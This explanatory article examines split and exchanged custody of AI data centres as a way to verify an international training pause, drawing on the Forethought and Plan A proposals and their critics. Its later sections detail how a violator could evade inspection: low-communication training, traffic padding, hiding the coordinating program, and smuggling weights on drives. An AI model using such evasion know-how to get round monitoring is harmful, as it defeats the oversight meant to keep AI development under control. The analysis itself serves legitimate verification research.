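# Splitting custody of AI clusters between countries as a way to verify a pause

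## Pause agreements, AI clusters and split custody

Split custody is a proposal to spread a large artificial intelligence (AI) project's data centres across several countries, with no single government controlling all of them. In exchanged custody, a variant meant for rivals, each side's data centres would be on or near the other's territory. Split custody has been proposed as a way to check an agreement to stop training more powerful AI, since a country can watch machines on its own soil. Nobody has built such an arrangement, and it is an open question whether it would make checking easier or harder.

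### Training runs and clusters

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what output it gives for each input. A training run is the computation that sets or improves these weights. The training program gives the model a batch of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the target, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for weeks or months. One chip would take far too long, so developers divide each batch among many chips. The chips combine their corrections before the next step so that they all continue from the same weights, which produces heavy traffic between them. At intervals, the operators save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which the run can restart after a crash.

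A cluster is a group of AI chips networked to work on one computation. It usually occupies one physical site but can extend over several. Most of the chips used to train a model can also run the finished model for users, which is called inference. This causes much of the difficulty in verifying a pause, because a hall of AI chips drawing full power looks the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

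Suppose a state, A, has a project with 400,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together they perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 72 days. The speed per chip and the size of the run are assumed figures.

### What a pause would forbid, and why rivals would want proof

Under a pause agreement, states would stop AI training above a stated limit, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The obvious unit for the limit is the number of operations a run uses. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart calls this measure useful but imperfect, because the most capable models usually, but not always, come from the largest runs. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is not neutral on whether to pause. It holds that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone,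 and it has drafted its own agreement.) Better algorithms get more out of the same computation, so the parties would have to revisit the limit. Training runs below the limit could continue, as could inference, so the data centres would remain and most would stay in use.

A government that pauses AI development while its rival secretly continues falls behind in a technology that both regard as a source of military and economic strength. If neither can check whether the other has stopped, each has a reason to keep going, even if both would prefer a joint halt. Companies face a similar problem. In September 2026, Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI developers, said that development needs to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026) observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading firms could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but competition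 had driven much of their progress, so the firms' proposals relied on collaboration and, to some extent, regulation.

There is also suspicion between Washington and Beijing that proposals to slow down are attempts to gain an advantage in the AI race. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing in the same essay in which he called for blocking chip sales to China and for other measures to keep the American lead. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of any such plan along with its safety benefits. When Reuters asked about the calls for a slowdown on 14 September, China's Foreign Ministry replied that threat narratives and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Zhao interpreted this as a response to how the calls were framed, which left open China's view of any particular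 mechanism.

Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is keeping the agreement. It has to work against a state, which is harder to verify than a company because, as MIRI points out, domestic firms tend to be less adversarial and less willing to break the law. The state under inspection also has legitimate secrets, including code, training data and weights that may be worth stealing, and it will resist any method of checking that exposes them.

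### Stopped, not resumed, and not running elsewhere

A verifier may have to show three different things, and good evidence for one of them can be useless for the others.

The simplest claim to verify is that a running job has stopped. Suppose country A halts a run on day 65 of 72. The verifier already knows the job and the cluster, and needs evidence about only one moment. But A may switch the chips to inference a minute later, so the verifier has to distinguish a real change of workload from a faked one.

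Showing that the job has not resumed takes longer, in principle as long as the pause lasts. On day 65 the run was nine-tenths complete, and a checkpoint preserves that work. With the full 400,000 chips, A would need about seven more days to finish. An inspector who visited once a month could find the cluster doing permitted work on two consecutive visits and miss the rest of the run between them. A checkpoint is also a set of files that someone could copy onto storage drives and carry to other chips, so even perfect evidence about the original cluster could not rule out that the job had resumed elsewhere.

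Finally, verification must show that no forbidden job runs elsewhere. This covers every suitable chip in the world, at both declared sites (those reported to the inspectorate, the body that checks compliance) and undeclared ones. Closely observing A's known cluster helps only by accounting for the chips there. It may even make the problem worse because, as MIRI notes, monitoring large data centres gives a cheat a reason to spread a run over many small ones. MIRI recommends tracking chips first and buildings second. Many data centres train no AI, and few suppliers can make the advanced chips, so the supply chain is easier to secure. Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it computes, which MIRI treats as a separate goal with separate methods, such as activity logs and power readings.

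### Who holds what at one site

"Custody" sounds like a single thing that a single party has. At a data centre it comes apart into at least five:

- The land. It belongs to the territory of the host, the state whose officials can reach the site. A foreign government can lease the plot, but the host's police still surround it, and only a special legal status like an embassy's would keep them out.
- The buildings and the power supply. A private company or a utility often holds these. Whoever controls the grid connection can starve the site of outside power, without learning anything about what the chips had been computing.
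- The chips. The owner may be the AI developer, a cloud company that rents them out, a government or an international body. Ownership and possession can part company here, since a host can seize chips that belong to someone else.
- The network links. Telecoms firms usually hold the cables outside the fence, under the host's law. The holder can measure traffic to other sites, slow it or cut it.
- The model weights. These normally belong to the developer, who may keep them encrypted. Unlike everything above, two parties can each hold a complete set, and a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place.

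The operator, the company or body that runs the machines day to day, may hold all of these except the territory, or hardly any of them. We can therefore tell from a site's location who can send police there, but not who can read the weights.

### Four layouts for the same 400,000 chips

In the first layout, open national sites, country A keeps all its chips at home, say 100,000 at each of four sites, and admits inspectors. MIRI suggests that inspectors could count the chips, look for tampering, audit security and install cameras for continuous monitoring, perhaps under an arrangement like that of START, the US–Russian nuclear arms treaty. These inspections could begin almost at once with existing technology. A continues to host and own the chips throughout, and its rival, country B, depends on the access that A grants.

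The second layout, the pooled international site, puts all 400,000 chips on one campus in a third country. An international body owns the chips and holds the model weights, while the third country holds the land and can cut the power. Countries A and B both send staff. Several parties share control of the project, but custody is not split because one country hosts all the chips.

In the third layout (allied hosts), A keeps one site of 100,000 chips and three of its allies host one each. The four sites train one model together, so they have to exchange synchronisation traffic, the data that keeps their copies of the model consistent. Each host can enter its own site and watch the links that leave it, but can't reach the other three sites. All four hosts are on A's side, and B may have no officials at any of the sites.

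The fourth layout, exchanged sites, also changes who owns the 400,000 chips. A and B now own 200,000 each. A's chips are in or near B's territory, and B's are in or near A's, so each government can reach the other's chips.

The differences show up if one host turns against the agreement, takes a checkpoint and uses every chip within its reach to complete the last tenth of the run:

| Layout | Sites | Host | Most chips within one host's reach | Days to finish the run on those chips |
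|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open national sites | 4 | A | 400,000 | 7 |
| Pooled international site | 1 | a third country | 400,000 | 7 |
| Allied hosts | 4 | A and three allies | 100,000 | 29 |
| Exchanged sites | 2 | A and B | 200,000 | 14 |

These figures are calculated only from the assumed speeds, on the assumption that the host can get past the locks and encryption and has no other chips hidden away.

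Only the last two layouts are split custody. For AI, they are still proposals, such as those from the research group Forethought and the one called Plan A. Proponents argue that each host country could see for itself what the machines on its soil are doing, without the owner's permission. It would then be hard to resume a run that needs several sites at once unless several governments missed it or kept quiet about it.

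The worry is that each additional site needs its own inspectors, seals and instruments, and gives a party another place to cheat. When different parties own the chips, land and cables, each can blame the others for a gap in the record.

### Where diplomacy stood in early December 2026

By then, the United States and China had a channel for talking about AI but very little in writing about limits. The talks began modestly, and some advisers wanted to keep them modest. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argued in July that the two countries should exchange technical practices without negotiating, and should avoid anything resembling arms control. It also recommended including senior officials and technical experts in the same delegation, after a 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled.

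On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, he presented this as a means of communication, not a treaty, and the American side kept export controls on chips out of the talks. On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, as quoted in CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. (The Trump administration prefers to call AI in general "superintelligence".) China's official account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), confirmed both and said the next round of the dialogue would be in November.

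Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese readout, Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The readout contains no mention of a pause or a formal session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the November round took place as planned.

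Trump went further the next day and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent reported one specific understanding, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that none of the summit's written statements include it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A pause would need much more than an unwritten rule with no means of checking compliance.

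American policy on where chips may be located was meanwhile moving away from anything like split custody. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. At his briefing on 20 November, Trump said his government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, KJZZ reported. If that became a firm rule, it would rule out allied hosts and exchanged sites for any project run by an American company, and also a pooled site outside the United States.

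Other routes had produced no binding limits. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject with a much longer diplomatic history, ended on 21 November with an agreement to keep talking until 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). U.S. Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development, VOA reported, while Trump said he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that the follow-up to Trump's September accord with American AI companies concerned internal controls and outside auditors, with an oversight committee due to meet by 31 January 2027. It also reported that Trump still maintained that nobody can put a brake on AI development.

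As far as public reporting shows, no pause agreement between states existed in early December 2026, and no government had announced negotiations towards one. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

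## Proposals that place AI clusters in several countries

No government is negotiating a pause, so the designs for split custody come from research groups. Two designs are detailed enough to examine. Forethought's plan would spread one joint project among the United States and its allies, while the AI Futures Project's plan would have the United States and China each build new data centres close to the other country. Both plans include ways to slow AI development but let it continue, so neither is strictly a pause agreement. Both groups chose their locations for reasons largely unrelated to inspection.

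### Forethought's allied project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) outlines a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project's working name is "Intelsat for AGI" because it is modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation that began running shared communications satellites in the 1960s. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

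The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. This monopoly is meant to let the project slow down, and Forethought thinks that even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. China could buy a stake but would not be a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would not agree to it.

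Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Forethought says that putting half in the United States would make the project more attractive to the US government, and that electricity is generally cheaper there and the supply would be easier to expand. Two safeguards would limit what the United States could do with its half.

The first is a set of kill switches, to which the leaders of every founding member would have access. The second is encryption of the model weights, with each founding member holding a part and two-thirds of them having to agree before anyone can decrypt. Forethought suggests a standard technique called Shamir's secret sharing. With nine members the threshold is six, and the scheme would work like this. The project encrypts the weights with a secret number, k, and picks a random curve of the form

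f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵.

Each government receives one point on the curve. Six points determine a curve of this form, so any six governments can pool their points, reconstruct it and find k. Five governments learn nothing about k, because for every possible value of k, a curve of this form passes through their five points. The United States would need five partners to unlock the weights, and any four members could keep them locked.

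Forethought says both safeguards are meant to guard against defection by the United States, such as taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. It does not separately explain why the other half should be abroad, but one of its general aims is to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The safeguards would give more protection than placing the chips in different countries. In the example of 400,000 chips, the United States could finish the interrupted run on its own half in about 14 days instead of seven, a delay of only about a week. Locked weights could stop the run, but only if every checkpoint was locked and nobody kept an unlocked copy. The weights normally have to be in usable form during training, so locking protects a stored checkpoint much better than a run in progress.

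Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the same plan, says in a footnote that the United States might not accept switches held by other countries. It offers a milder variant, credited to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founding member owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own share if it thinks others are breaking the terms. An ally could then withdraw its contribution, but the American share would keep running.

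The plan's draft treaty has some verification clauses, but they cover training outside the project. A member that wants to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations needs the organisation's approval and must accept oversight to verify that the model is not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. A non-member in good standing must "verifiably" not have trained above the same limit without permission. The draft doesn't specify how anyone would check, and it gives the countries hosting the project's own data centres no inspection duties. It also allows a single founding member to host the whole non-American half, so there might be only two hosts.

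The draft reserves all of the project's computing power for founding members' territory, so China would host none of it even if it joined. That makes sense for a plan to restrain the United States, but it is a serious gap for a pause between the two countries, because China would have the most reason to doubt an American halt and would depend on reports from America's allies.

Building the allied half would also take time. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Australia and South Korea, both founders in Forethought's plan, had no major clusters of AI chips publicly known to be operating. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. Carnegie wants allies to host more because it expects hosts to help shape the future of AI, so its argument is again not about inspection.

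### Plan A: American chips in Mongolia, Chinese chips in Canada

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The group calls this year-by-year scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the next. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the plan, say one purpose of the delay is to keep the whole process reversible.

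Reversibility matters so much because Plan A restrains progress in software but lets the stock of chips grow enormously, and whoever wants to race could use those chips if the deal collapsed. Plan A argues that extra computing power lets developers use safer, less efficient methods, and that chips are easier to keep away from secret projects than ideas are.

Tom Davidson quantified this danger in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. On his reading of the scenario, total computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion would therefore be 25 times faster than without the deal, and one that would have lasted a year could be over in two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040,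 the explosion would be about 600 times faster and could be over in less than a day.

Plan A's answer is to make the new chips easy to destroy. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and China builds its own in Canada, on the American border. The chips also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other side, without which they stop working. The authors call the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction. (Davidson describes it as covering nearly all American data centres, whereas the plan moves only the chips built after the deal. By 2033 that distinction hardly matters: if the stock has grown a hundredfold, about 99 per cent of it is new.)

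The case for these places rests on what each army could and could not defend. The United States could not hold data centres in Mongolia against China, so if the deal failed, its best move would be to destroy them as it left so that China could not use them. China would be in the same position in Canada, so neither country would need to bomb the other. The proposal avoids more distant sites out of concern that they would invite a war over the chips, let one side seize and hold its own chips, or make destruction require so many resources that neither side would bother. Each country would also keep an agreed reserve in "cold storage" to fall back on, sized to reflect the balance of computing power before the deal.

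This deterrence argument resembles the 2025 doctrine of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect rivals to sabotage it. The sabotage could range from covertly degrading a training run to striking a data centre. That doctrine relies on threats to data centres in the state's own territory, whereas Plan A moves them abroad, where destroying them is easier and less likely to start a war.

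### Who would watch the sites in Plan A

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the monitoring in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They then trace existing chips using chip companies' sales records and the size and power demand of the largest data centres. Nearly all chips then go to licensed data centres, and each side may send auditors into the other's to check that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. Other auditors in the chip factories track where new chips go.

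In this account, the monitors come from the rival country and are admitted under the agreement. Mongolian and Canadian officials have no part in the monitoring. American auditors could inspect Chinese machines in Canada, but with the same right of entry and equipment, they could inspect them just as well in Shanghai.

Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The location of the new data centres does not address the other 1.5 per cent, which a cheat would have hidden before the deal began. Auditing the declared sites also becomes harder as computing power grows under the plan. If the parties could tolerate secret misuse of chips equal to 1 per cent of the 2030 stock, that amount would be only 0.01 per cent of a stock a hundred times larger, so the auditors would have to account for 99.99 per cent of what the chips do.

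Alexander says the equipment would take one or two years to get ready. But Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not yet exist. Core work on physical inspection, preventing leaks through side channels and large-scale monitoring had not started or was not on track. Both could be right if Alexander means one or two years after someone starts seriously funding the work. Either way, the sites' usefulness for verification depends far more on the equipment than on which country they are in.

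### Objections to the siting scheme

Friedman's most direct complaint is that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are sovereign states. Host governments have their own interests and leverage, and he expects them to bargain over technology, security guarantees and a share of the profits. Alexander does present hosting as a benefit to other countries, mentioning data centres on their territory among the rewards for joining. But this addresses only their initial consent. A government that can reach the buildings can also threaten to close them, restrict the auditors or ask for better terms every few years.

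Placing American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada would leave the United States more exposed than China. Mongolia borders only China and Russia, so every cable out of an American data centre there would have to cross one of them. China might be able to measure the traffic without anyone's permission, which would help it verify an American halt, but it could also cut the traffic off. Canada has three coasts, so Chinese data centres there would not have to send their data through the United States.

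Friedman also doubts that vulnerability brings stability. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive a first strike, so neither side has to rush to fire. Data centres beside a rival's border, by contrast, are valuable and easy to destroy. An owner might feel pressed to use them before losing them, and either side could destroy them in a false alarm.

Davidson has a related but opposite worry, that neither country would destroy the other's data centres even after a violation. In ordinary nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. By the same reasoning, China would not destroy American sites after an American violation, since it would then lose its own. Yet Plan A works only if China would do it. By the scenario's figures, China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much after both fell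 back on their cold storage. The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the violator could quickly rebuild. Davidson suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which shows that he has little trust in governments to carry it out.

Davidson's objection about speed matters more for verification. If an intelligence explosion can finish in days, detection that takes several days may come too late. The violator could copy its weights out before the data centres were destroyed, or fly in troops to defend them. An ordinary pause with a modest stock of chips could tolerate slower inspections. Plan A lets the stock grow, so its monitoring has to meet a much harder standard. Davidson, who says he is no verification expert, thinks high reliability would be very difficult to achieve against an opponent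 with millions of capable AIs looking for weaknesses.

The exchange also becomes awkward with a third power. Davidson asks where Europe's data centres would go if Europe caught up. Some would presumably be within reach of the United States and others of China, so neither country could shut down all of Europe's computing power alone, and the United States would have to trust China to do its part.

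Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that Plan A is only half an agreement because it explains in detail how to make chip use visible and how to destroy chips, but says almost nothing about how the two governments would decide what to prohibit. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents settle the dispute by shouting and making threats. The critique asks whether the plan is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

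One of Plan A's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better one. The author argued that even without it, research transparency and mutual vulnerability would improve on the status quo. The critic answered that the lack of structure is itself a reason for governments to refuse. They would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for the definite danger that a rival could cripple their economy, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI. The critic added that radar can show that missiles are in the air, but governments might have to rely on a panel of experts, who rarely agree, to tell them that an AI project is dangerous.

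The critic seems right about Plan A, which requires repeated decisions about which new methods are safe as the permitted level of capability rises. The problem is smaller for a pause with a fixed limit on operations. The parties could still disagree about whether a job counts as training, but they would have settled the main question before inspections began.

The same critic also objects on privacy grounds that optical taps would let governments read what passes through AI services, and that the plan caps how much computing can run without keeping users' data. The author replied that Plan A would still work tolerably well with much more private use, and thought the alternatives, except for a full shutdown, would lead to worse surveillance.

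Friedman would rather begin with narrow obligations and limited inspections, including managed access to declared civilian clusters. This approach needs no data centres abroad. Friedman also reports that individual authors at the AI Futures Project give their own plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and that their analysis puts the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at about 48 per cent.

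### Easier verification is an inference

Nobody seems to have argued directly that placing clusters in several countries makes a halt easier to verify. Forethought proposes dispersing the project's data centres so that the United States cannot take the project over, and the AI Futures Project proposes dispersal so that both sides can destroy the chips if the deal fails. Any argument that these arrangements would help verification has to be inferred from what else they would make possible.

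The case for placing clusters in several countries starts with host countries' access to the sites on their own territory. A host that doesn't own the project also has less reason than the owner to hide a violation. If a run needs several sites at once, one observant and honest host would be enough to expose it.

Forethought's layout only partly meets these conditions. Foreign officials could observe half the chips, but the United States could resume a run more slowly on its own half without them seeing it. The allies might also share the United States' interest in staying ahead of China, so their reports could reassure each other that the Americans had stopped but fail to convince China.

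Under Plan A, each superpower's new chips would sit in a single country other than its rival. China could send troops into Mongolia, but its only legal right to enter an American data centre there would be the one the agreement gives its auditors. A secret American run would need one host government to keep quiet or fail to notice. The scheme exchanges custody between the two projects without splitting either project's chips among several countries, so it lacks the safeguard of several hosts who must all be fooled.

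Deterrence gives each side some reason to want AI projects to be visible. A state that threatens to sabotage or destroy a forbidden project has to know which project is forbidden and whether it is still running. Otherwise it may attack permitted work or miss a violation. This applies to both Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and Plan A, and it is a reason to allow monitoring of data centres wherever they are.

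Among these defences against breakout, the "continue" messages come closest to also providing evidence of a halt. If the American chips cannot work without the messages, China can stop sending them and know that those chips have stopped, without having to interpret what they were computing. Forethought's kill switches would do something similar for an allied project. But the verifier has to be sure that the lock works, and Davidson points out that a violator might already have secretly disabled it. Checking the lock requires access to the hardware both before and after the halt. Placing the chips abroad may help with that access, but locked chips on American soil would also stop if the messages stopped.

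## What a host can see of a training run

Split custody can help only if a host learns something useful from the machines on its territory. Suppose one ally hosts 100,000 of the project's 400,000 chips, as in the allied-hosts layout. On day 65 the project announces that it has halted its run, and the ally's government wants to check. Without the operator's help, it can consult customs records, electricity meters and the telecoms firms that run the cables. It can also send in the police, but they would need the operator's help to make sense of what they found.

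In their Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues separate unilateral methods, which work without the inspected state's cooperation, from cooperative ones, in which that state helps to prove its own compliance. They consider unilateral methods of limited use for AI, because no state can reliably get detailed knowledge of what another's computers are doing. A host gets much closer than a satellite does and can measure a lot about the building, but it still needs the operator's help to find out what the chips are computing.

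### Chips, power, heat and repairs

The host can learn from customs records how many chips entered the country. To confirm that they are still in the racks, someone has to count them, and cameras or seals can then show that none have left. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the survey behind MIRI's summary, considers another method for states without access. Chips would prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since a quick answer can't have come from far away. But anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its answers. A host that can count the chips in person doesn't need this method, but a count doesn't show what the chips are doing.

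The host can learn a little more from the site's electricity use. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the power use of about 3.7 million chips at 10 GW, or 2.7 kW per chip including cooling and other equipment. At that rate the ally's site would draw roughly 270 MW. The grid company can see this load without the operator's consent, and encryption doesn't hide it. If the operator switches the chips off, the load collapses, which is good evidence that the run has stopped at that site. But if the operator moves the chips to inference, as most pause agreements would allow, the load might hardly change.

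Power readings are better at exposing a false declaration of size than at telling one kind of work from another. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes energy monitoring among 12 methods because a known site might use more power than its reported activity explains. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably defeat attempts to identify the kind of work from power draw, although this might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could record how known jobs behave. That would require the operator's consent. The grid company's meter also doesn't record electricity generated on site. According to Epoch AI, xAI and Meta have supplied the first stages of large data centres with hundreds of megawatts of their own generation. The host of such a site would have to meter the fuel as well.

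Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so a thermal camera or a flow meter on the cooling water gives the host a second estimate of the power draw. This helps if the host suspects that someone has bypassed the electricity meter, but the host learns nothing more about the work from it. A rough estimate of a site's size doesn't require custody. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database, uses satellite images and building permits to estimate computing power and electricity use. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites with about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. In November Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. The host's readings are continuous and more precise than such outside estimates.

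The host can also watch how often technicians come to repair the machines. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use Meta's records from training its Llama 3 model to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 48 failures a day. A site that has shut down should need few technicians and spare parts. But Cankaya and colleagues found no comparable figures for inference, so the host couldn't use the rate of repairs to tell inference from training.

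Repair visits matter more as a chance for someone to carry the model out. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights) takes up 2 TB at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a single drive. If the drive is encrypted, a guard who finds it in a technician's bag can't tell what is on it. The host could search bags without anyone's permission, but a workable rule, such as destroying every failed drive on site, would need the operator's agreement.

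### How a run spans several sites

The simplest way to train one model at several sites is to give each site a complete copy and have the sites combine their corrections after every step, as the chips within one site do. Google trained its Gemini models this way, according to Lockwood's *multicluster training*. It used groups of 4,096 chips at multiple sites, and each group held one copy. Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA has tested the method on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centres 1,000 km apart.

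One organisation can control a training run spread across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) contrasts OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which one company coordinated across many sites, with INTELLECT-1, which used machines lent by many contributors. A project with allied hosts would resemble the GPT-4.5 run. The hosts would control the land, but one organisation would run the training and know what every site was doing.

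Epoch AI's study tests how far this method could go, using a hypothetical network of 23 data centres beside existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Together they would use 10 GW and spend about 100 days training a model with 72 trillion parameters, far larger than any whose size is public. The sites would exchange corrections after every step, about every five seconds. To keep the delay below 5 per cent of the computing time, each exchange would have to finish within a quarter of a second.

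Distance adds little delay to a training run split between sites, because light takes only 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 km of fibre. The amount of data is much more demanding, and each pair of neighbouring sites would need a link of 6 petabits (6,000 trillion bits) a second in each direction. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. It still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power, because separate sites bring more points of failure, more complicated software and more permits.

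The study is a calculation for one country on one landmass. Each of its links would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, so a project of that size with hosts on different continents would have trouble synchronising at every training step. Companies lay dedicated fibre for this kind of training, and a host would almost certainly notice such a link and notice when its traffic stopped.

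Low-communication training removes much of this evidence. In DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy for some number of steps, H, without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved. With M sites, the average change is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m),

where θ_old is the set of weights they all started from and θ_m is the set that site m has reached. A second optimisation rule turns this average into an update to the shared model, and every site continues from the result. If H is 100, the sites send a hundredth of the data.

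Plain DiLoCo still sends that data in large bursts. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times, so the traffic is lower and steadier. The sites can also keep computing during the exchanges. Both versions require all the sites to keep pace with each other.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) drop that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each group of chips trains at its own speed and sends fragments to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived and sends back the updated version. In most tests, the program needed a contribution from only one group to proceed. They simulated hardware failures in a system of 1.2 million chips and found that eight such groups would spend 88 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for conventional training that can continue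 without failed machines. The models they trained, which had up to 9 billion parameters, scored about as well as conventionally trained ones.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions with only 2 to 5 Gbit/s between them. This was a real test over long distances, but the model was about eighty times smaller than a trillion-parameter model.

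This design makes one host's observations much less informative. A group of chips can drop out for hours and then rejoin while the rest of the run continues, so the ally on day 65 can't infer from a silent site that the run has stopped elsewhere. Whether several hosts could establish this together is a separate question. The central program, which holds the current version of the whole model, runs on ordinary processors, so an operator could put it in a building with no AI chips, where an inspectorate that only counts chips would never look.

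### The traffic of a declared run

The traffic a host could detect on the cables depends on how often the sites exchange corrections and how much they compress them. Suppose the project has declared a model with one trillion parameters, each step takes 10 seconds, and each site sends one full set of corrections per exchange. At two bytes per parameter, a full set is 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. If the sites exchange at every step, each sends an average of 1.6 Tbit/s. If they exchange every 100 steps, this falls to 16 Gbit/s. If they also compress the data by a factor of 150, it falls to about 107 Mbit/s, which a good office internet connection could carry.

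The host has to find this among the site's other traffic. Cankaya and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that a busy chip produces 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second and that sending each one to a customer separately takes about 200 bytes. At those rates, 100,000 chips serving customers would send out 320 Gbit/s.

| How the sites exchange corrections | Average sent by each site | Compared with 320 Gbit/s of customer traffic | Sent by each site in the last tenth of the run |
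|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1.6 Tbit/s | 5 times as much | 124,000 TB |
| Every 100 steps | 16 Gbit/s | 5 per cent | 1,240 TB |
| Every 100 steps, compressed 150 times | 107 Mbit/s | 0.03 per cent | 8 TB |

The last row, with 15,000 times less traffic than exchanging at every step, is an assumption about what might become possible. In Google DeepMind's simulation of eight data centres, Decoupled DiLoCo reduced the required bandwidth by a factor of only about 236, from 198 to 0.84 Gbit/s. The same reduction would bring this example to about 7 Gbit/s, or 2 per cent of the customer traffic.

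A telecoms firm can tell the host how much data leaves the site, when, and to which address. Encryption hides the contents, so the host cannot tell a correction to a model from an answer to a customer. The operator can also hide the destination by sending the data through intermediate addresses, and hide the amount and timing by keeping the link full of meaningless encrypted data at all hours.

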